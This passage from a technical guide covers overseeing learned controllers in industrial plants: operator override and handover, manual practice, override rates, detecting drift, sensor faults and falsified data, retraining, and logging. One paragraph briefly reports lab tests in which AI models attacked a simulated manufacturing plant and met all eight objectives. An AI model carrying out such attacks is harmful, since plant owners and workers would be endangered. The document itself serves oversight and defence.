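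Asking operators which display they like is not enough to evaluate the displays. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups did, although the AI group was faster at the simpler faults.

### Who may override, and how handover works

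Any operator on shift should be able to stop the model without asking a manager. Owners should put that permission in writing and say that nobody will be blamed for an unnecessary stop, so that operators don't feel they have to call first, as some did at ENEOS. Restarting the model can require a second person, because a delay in restarting usually only reduces efficiency. Changes to the model's limits should go through the same engineering review as any other change to the controls.

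Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who takes over suddenly when the model is stopped has no such preparation, so the fallback controller should hold the plant steady while they catch up. The operator can then take manual control of only the loops that need it.

The screen can help operators take over faster by briefly summarizing the settings the model changed in the last hour, any equipment out of service, the measurements closest to their limits and the reason control is passing to the operator. Operators should be able to call up this summary at any time, including before they decide to stop the model. Shift handovers should include the same information, along with any recent overrides and any new version of the model. Without it, the next crew might restart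 a model that the last crew had stopped for a good reason.

The operator also needs to know when the handover is complete. If the model has released a valve but the operator believes the model is still controlling it, nobody is controlling it. The system should prompt the operator to confirm taking over, and the fallback should keep control until then.

The plant's logs might also show when an operator needs help. Abbas and colleagues used alarms, process readings and participants' actions to predict which participants would fail during the alarm flood, and reported 95.8% accuracy. A plant could use such a warning to call a second operator. But the data came from a small group of mostly inexperienced people facing one known fault, so the method would need testing on real crews first.

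### Practising manual control

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't possible. A simple simulator is enough to teach them how the process generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Operators of a cooling plant could set the temperatures themselves for an hour on a mild day, while reactor operators should normally practise in a simulator.

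Running the plant on its fallback controller tests the controller but gives people little practice, so owners need to schedule manual sessions as well. They also need to track how much practice each person gets. If a plant has five crews and one manual session a month, each crew gets a turn only every five months, and one confident operator may do all the work during that session.

Drills should include faults operators haven't seen before. Engineers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can teach general methods, such as comparing the flow in with the flow out or bringing the plant to a stable state before looking for the cause. Bainbridge warns against training operators only to follow procedures, because they are there partly to handle situations the procedures don't cover. The best automated plants may need to spend the most on training, since their operators get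 the least practice from ordinary work.

Plants should use the times from these drills to update the time budget. If crews that used to stop the tank's inflow in eight minutes now take eleven, the alarm has to go off at 74.5% instead of 76%, or the plant needs an automatic response. Managers can also use the drill times to measure skill loss before a real emergency exposes it.

### Reading override rates

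The override rate is the share of the model's actions or recommendations that people reject or reverse. A very low rate may mean that the model is excellent, or that operators have stopped checking or believe they aren't allowed to intervene. A very high rate may mean that the model is poor, that the display is confusing, or that operators reject anything that differs from their habits.

The rate can't distinguish a careful crew from a careless one. Suppose two crews each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad:

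| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Good recommendations rejected, out of 980 | 4 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Crew A catches nearly all the errors, while Crew B misses nearly all of them and rejects more good advice. To tell the crews apart, engineers have to review a random sample of the recommendations operators accepted as well as the ones they rejected. They can judge each recommendation by what happened afterwards and by simulating the alternative.

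Planting bad recommendations in the live system would measure this more directly, but it could be dangerous. Bainbridge also warns that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. It is better to plant the bad recommendations in a simulator, where operators know that some of the advice will be wrong.

Engineers should break the override rate down by shift, type of action, model version and stated reason, because an average can hide important patterns. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Such a plant's monthly override rate could look moderate even if nearly all the overrides happened at night. If most rejections concern one pump, the operators may know something about it that the sensors don't measure.

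## Detecting drift, sensor faults and manipulation in operation

Override rates reveal only the problems that operators notice. The controller can hide a fault from operators, as with the clogged outlet, so an owner also needs checks that work when nobody suspects a problem.

### How a tested system goes wrong

| Cause | What happens | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing equipment or new feedstock | The same action has a different effect | Predictions miss in one direction |
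| Stuck or recalibrated sensor | The model acts on a reading that has frozen or jumped | A flat line, or a step on a maintenance day |
| Training on its own results | The data cover fewer and fewer actions | Settings cluster in a narrow band |
| A reward that omits a cost | The model saves energy at the expense of something nobody counted | More valve movements or motor starts |
| Two controllers in conflict | Each one corrects for the other's moves | Swings in step, or one output stuck at its limit |
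| Falsified data | The model and operators act on a false picture of the plant | Records that disagree with an independent gauge |

Drift is a change in the plant or its data that makes a trained model less accurate. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes real drift from virtual drift. In real drift, the relation the model learned has changed, as when dirt in a heat exchanger reduces the heat removed by the same water flow. In virtual drift, the relation still holds but the inputs have changed, as in a heatwave hotter than any in the training data. Old data are still correct after virtual drift, but can make the model less accurate after real drift.

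The speed of the change matters too. A new feedstock causes abrupt drift, fouling causes incremental drift, and seasonal changes cause recurring drift. Engineers can sometimes plan for a known kind of ageing. Bloor and colleagues, for example, describe a controller in which a learned agent keeps updating the parameters of an MPC model as a catalyst loses activity.

A model that retrains on its own results can keep repeating a choice that is no longer the best. For example, if it always chooses water at 43°F for a year, its recent data will contain nothing about 45°F, so retraining won't reveal that a repaired cooling tower has made 45°F the better choice. The cooling algorithm BCOOLER avoided this by exploring in 5% of its decisions.

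*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) gives an example of a reward with a missing cost. Its controller for a simulated data centre receives, at each step,

reward = −0.5 × (power ÷ maximum power) − 0.0025 × (degrees outside 20–26°C ÷ a scaling constant)

This formula doesn't account for wear. If two policies produce the same power use and temperatures, they earn the same reward, even if one moves a valve 10 times a day and the other 200 times. A valve that wears out after 100,000 movements would last 27 years under the first policy and 16 months under the second. The formula also treats 25.9°C as no worse than 23°C. A policy that saves energy by running near the top of the band leaves very little margin for error if a thermometer reads low.

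Two controllers can also conflict. Suppose one raises the chilled-water temperature to save chiller power, and another speeds up the fans to keep the room cool. Because the room stays cool, the first controller keeps warming the water until the fans reach full speed. The chiller's meter shows a saving, but the site's total energy use may have risen. Engineers can test for this by holding one controller's output fixed for an hour and checking whether the other settles.

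Aramco's Fadhili gas plant runs several learned policies on one unit, so such tests would be useful there. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports better stability and far fewer manual interventions, but does not cover faults or how the policies affect each other.

### A thermometer that slowly reads two degrees low

Suppose a model adjusts the cold-water valve for a server room to keep the supply air at 18°C. The servers draw 50 kW, and a steady airflow of 5 kg per second carries away their heat, warming by 10°C. Then the supply-air thermometer begins to drift, reading too low by another 0.02°C each day.

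Each day the air appears slightly too cool, so the model closes the valve a little. The air warms until the thermometer reads 18°C again. After 100 days:

| | Day 0 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply air, measured | 18°C | 18°C |
| Supply air, true | 18°C | 20°C |
| Return air, measured | 28°C | 30°C |
| Valve opening | 50% | 40% |
| Server power | 50 kW | 50 kW |

The supply reading is exactly on target. Return air at 30°C is also within its usual range, because the room gets that warm on busy days. The safety filter compares 18°C with its limit and passes every action. Reported energy use also falls, because the pumps are moving less cold water.

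A heat balance would catch the fault. The heat that the air picks up, in kilowatts, is

airflow × 1.0 × (return temperature − supply temperature) = 5 × 1.0 × (30 − 18) = 60 kW

The servers draw only 50 kW, and almost all of that becomes heat, so the extra 10 kW in the heat balance can't be real. The balance shows that the airflow, power or one of the temperature readings is wrong, but not which. A technician with a handheld thermometer could find out in a few minutes. If ordinary meter errors can add up to 8%, the balance can't detect a bias below 0.8°C, so it couldn't detect this fault before day 40.

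An energy balance has to include the faulty sensor to detect its fault. Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, studied biased supply-air thermometers in a simulated air-handling unit. An energy balance on the box where outdoor and return air mix did not detect the bias, because the thermometer was downstream of the box. They also cite an earlier simulation in which a 2°C bias in a room thermometer was visible in the position of the cooling valve, while the thermometer's readings looked normal.

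Chahine and Noura predicted each temperature from the other sensors, using a model trained on fault-free data, and looked for readings that differed from the prediction. When the supply-air thermometer read 2°C high, the method scored an AUC of 0.9992. AUC is the chance that a faulty period gets a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The biased thermometer ranked first or second among the suspects in all four tests of that unit. Comparing each valve's commanded and actual positions then separated sensor faults from stuck valves. However, the data were simulated, the bias was constant, and the model was trained on most of a fault-free year. An old plant may have no period that engineers know to be free of faults.

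### What bad readings do to a learned controller

In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave false temperatures to a learned controller in a simulated four-zone building. When each reading had an 80% chance of being replaced by a random value between 10 and 40°C, the comfort violation rate rose from at most 1.4% to between 36% and 60%, depending on the zone. Energy cost fell by 27%, so an owner who checked only the bill would have thought the controller was doing better.

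The researchers then added one network to estimate the temperature from past readings and another to choose between the estimate and the sensor reading. Violations fell to about 4% or less, but energy cost 24% more than with no faults. Random jumps are easy to distinguish from recent history. A drift of 0.02°C a day would be much harder to catch this way, because the past readings would drift too.

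Sensor errors don't always do much harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated a simple controller that increases ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. With eight times the normal sensor drift, 7.0% of its decisions differed from those of a controller with perfect readings, compared with 1.2% without drift. Energy use, air quality and comfort hardly changed, partly because unnecessary and missed interventions roughly cancelled out.

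The drift in that simulation varied randomly up and down, so its errors averaged about zero. Saad Saoud didn't test a lasting bias like the thermometer's, which he expects may do more damage. He also found that smoothing the readings made the controller's decisions worse. Using the median of the last three readings raised disagreement from 2.6% to 6.3% under normal drift, because the smoothed value lagged behind the real one.

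### Monitors and their blind spots

| Monitor | Does it catch the two-degree fault? | What else it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error over time | Only if the reference model isn't retrained | Changes whose effects haven't appeared yet |
| Comparison of input distributions | In the valve position, not in the faulty reading | Changed relations between inputs that keep their usual ranges |
| Ensemble disagreement | Probably not, since the readings look familiar | Errors that all the networks share |
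| Mass and energy balances | Yes, if the faulty sensor is in the balance | Faults smaller than the meters' own errors |
| Override and fallback counts | No, until someone feels the heat | Anything that operators and filters can't see |

Prediction error is the most natural thing to monitor, but it often gives a late warning. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that the error may rise only after the process has changed, especially when the change is gradual. In the server room, the drift would barely affect the error of a model that predicts 15 minutes ahead, because the thermometer drifts by only 0.0002°C in that time. Frequent retraining hides the drift further. Keeping a frozen copy of the original model, which estimates the return temperature from the supply temperature, airflow and server load, helps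 reveal it. On day 100, the copy would predict 28°C, while the sensor reads 30°C.

A common measure for comparing input distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all ranges of [new share × log(new share ÷ old share)]

Suppose the valve used to spend 20% of its time below 40% open, 60% between 40% and 60%, and 20% above 60%, but now spends 50%, 40% and 10% of its time in those ranges. The divergence is about 0.23, whereas identical distributions would give zero. The supply temperature would give a value close to zero, because the model keeps its reading at 18°C. Engineers should therefore monitor what the controller does as well as what it measures, and compare periods with similar weather and load, since a cool month could change the valve's positions just as much.

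*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed alarm thresholds don't work well because the normal variation in industrial data keeps changing. Its method measures how far each window of data is from a baseline, then compares each new distance with the growing record of earlier ones. This saves manual tuning, but a slow enough drift could become part of the record and start to count as normal.

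Balances based on physical laws avoid that problem, because energy is conserved in every season. *Combining knowledge and historical data for system-level fault diagnosis of HVAC systems* combines such laws with known links between components, using a separate diagnostic model for each operating mode. In simulations, the links improved diagnosis, especially with few sensors. However, a balance needs enough meters, and many plants don't measure every flow.

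A falling number of overrides, like the one reported at Fadhili, is ambiguous, so it should never be the only monitor.

### Drift detection on steel-mill data

Drift detectors can detect a change, but they are much worse at telling whether it is harmful. In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated data from a cold rolling mill, which squeezes steel strip between rolls to make it thinner. The simulator was based on measurements from a real mill. The data stream had 10,000 samples covering four products and a bearing failure that began while the second product was running.

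Four standard anomaly detectors, trained on the main product, tended to flag both the new products and the failure. A plant using them could get an alarm at every product change.

The researchers' own method used the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM. It found all four changes, each of them abrupt:

| Change | True sample | Detected at | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
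| Second product | 8,000 | 8,010 | 10 |
| Bearing failure | 8,500 | 8,550 | 50 |
| Third product | 9,000 | 9,042 | 42 |
| Fourth product | 9,500 | 9,515 | 15 |

The failure took the longest to detect, after a tenth of its samples had passed. After each change, the method retrained its anomaly model in small batches and plotted how much each sensor contributed to the result. When the model adapted to the failure, the contributions of the motor current and torque on the damaged stand shifted clearly. An expert from the mill agreed with the results. But an automatic detector for these shifts also flagged torque on two healthy stands. The researchers left the final decision to a person and say that gradual changes remain a difficult problem.

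A simpler check might have separated the bearing failure from the product changes. The mill schedules its product switches, so a change in current and torque when no switch is scheduled is suspicious. In this stream, only the bearing failure produced such a change.

Good tests of drift detectors are rare because nobody knows exactly when drift began in most real data. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) explains that researchers therefore rely almost entirely on synthetic data, or judge detectors by a model's accuracy instead. It argues against using accuracy this way and for measures that compare the time of each alarm with the time of the real change. A buyer could ask a vendor to run its detector on the plant's past sensor data and see whether it flags the dates of known repairs.

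### Checking for falsified data

An intruder who changes sensor data could cause the same symptoms as a broken sensor. Xu and colleagues note that their false readings could come from either. The checks above still help, but they are weaker against someone who makes several false readings agree. People therefore need at least one measurement that doesn't pass through the control network, such as one from a gauge on the pipe or the electricity company's meter.

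CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sources, including separate sensors and their own senses. Security staff should also check that the model, its limits and its training data match the approved copies, and that every setpoint change in the plant has a matching entry in the log. Engineers need to keep any false data as evidence and exclude it from retraining.

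Falsified records can cause losses even if the equipment is undamaged. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece from October 2026, points out that a manufacturer might be unable to prove how it made a batch, and customers might refuse the batch. The article recommends taking independent production measurements and agreeing with buyers beforehand on when to quarantine goods.

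Laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton prompted the article. In the tests, AI models attacked a simulated manufacturing plant and achieved all eight objectives, but people approved every action that could have a physical effect. The company chose the objectives and didn't name the models, and nobody has independently repeated the tests. The tests are a reason for owners to check their defences, but they don't show how likely an attack is.

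### When to take control away from the model

Owners should decide in advance what each warning leads to. For the server room, the rules might be:

| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| Heat balance off by more than 8% for a day | A technician checks the sensors, and the model may not reduce cooling further |
| Heat balance off by more than 15%, or two thermometers 1.5°C apart | The fallback controller takes over, using a thermometer that someone has checked |
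| Any server inlet above its temperature limit | Automatic full cooling, whichever controller is running |

Switching back to conventional control leaves a sensor error in place. A PID loop using the same thermometer would also supply air at 20°C while the thermometer read 18°C. The fallback therefore needs a different sensor or a conservative fixed valve position.

CISA also advises owners to keep an inventory of the AI components and everything that relies on them. Without one, engineers might stop the cooling model and forget that a maintenance forecast still uses its estimates.

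### Retraining as a change to the plant

Retraining a model in response to drift can teach it to accept a fault. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues warn that an adaptive system may treat a failure as a healthy change and adjust to it. In the server room, a model retrained on day 100 would learn that return air is normally 12°C warmer than supply air. If a technician then recalibrated the thermometer, the model would predict return air two degrees too warm and might cool more than necessary.

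CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data and validating them in a simulator before use. This is sensible as long as engineers first find out why the old model was failing. Dirt in a heat exchanger may justify retraining, but a biased thermometer needs repair, and engineers should correct or remove its readings before using the data.

Plants already have a process for such decisions, called management of change. Before anyone alters equipment, software or a procedure, engineers review what could go wrong and a named person approves it. For a retrained model, the review should establish:

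- why the old version is no longer good enough, and whether a repair would solve the problem
- which dates the training data cover, and what faults or maintenance occurred then
- how the new version behaves in the old tests and in the situation that prompted the change
- whether the limits, alarms and fallback still suit it
- how operators will learn of the change, and how to undo it

For a model that retrains daily, like BCOOLER, the owner can instead approve the retraining procedure once, including its automated tests and the largest permitted change in behaviour. Automatic retraining should then pause whenever sensors are worked on, inputs are added or the reward is changed, until an engineer has looked at the change.

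Version control lets engineers undo a change. Each version needs a permanent identifier linked to its code, training data, reward, limits and test results. Engineers should keep the last approved version ready to run, but they can't assume it is safe to restore, because it may never have controlled equipment installed since then, such as a new pump.

### What the log must hold

An investigator should be able to reconstruct any action from the log without asking the vendor what probably happened. That requires:

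| Record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Raw readings, with times of measurement and arrival | Whether a sensor or the network was at fault |
| The inputs after gap-filling and correction | What the model actually received |
| Versions of the model, code and limits, plus any random numbers | Whether engineers can repeat the decision |
| The proposed action and the predictions behind it | What the model got wrong |
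| Changes by the filter and DCS, and the position the valve reached | Whether the equipment did what the model proposed |
| Who or what was in control, with overrides and reasons | Who could have intervened |
| Calibrations, repairs, product changes and approvals | Whether the plant had changed |

Limited storage is rarely a good reason to leave data out of the record. A model with 50 inputs and 12 settings that acts every five minutes produces 17,856 numbers a day, or about 52 megabytes a year at eight bytes each. Raw data from fast sensors take more space, but engineers can store the readings around each decision in full and summarise the rest.

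The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for slow faults. If a plant keeps only six months of logs and discovers a thermometer's drift eight months after it began, the readings from before the drift will be gone. With at least two years of logs, engineers can compare the same season in different years. The model and ordinary user accounts should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them.

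### The incident record

It is very hard to find public reports of a learned controller or detector contributing to damage, a shutdown or a near miss in a working plant. Most warnings about these systems come from forecasts or laboratory tests.

Express Computer's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could trigger shutdown of national infrastructure by 2028* reports a prediction by Gartner, a research firm, that a configuration error in an AI system could shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner gives the example of a power-grid model that mistakes normal demand for instability and disconnects customers. The mechanism is plausible, but the article cites no past case and gives no basis for the date.

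Conventional controllers also have trouble with hidden faults. *Fault-Tolerant Temperature Control of HRSG Superheaters* (2025) describes a power-plant boiler with a valve that leaked even when nominally closed, and whose measured behaviour did not match the commands. Under a PI controller with fixed settings, the steam temperature rose to nearly 523°C, which set off high-level warnings and brought the boiler close to an automatic shutdown. If a learned policy had been in control, the same valve fault might have become well known as an AI near miss.

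The record is probably thin for several reasons. Few learned models appear to be allowed to act alone. Companies seldom have to disclose an upset that hurt nobody. Much of the public information comes from suppliers, who have little reason to describe failures. An investigator may also record a bad sensor as the cause without asking why the model acted on its readings.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may reveal some cases, but it covers only high-risk systems, which leaves out most energy optimisers. Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many learned controllers are running or for how many hours.
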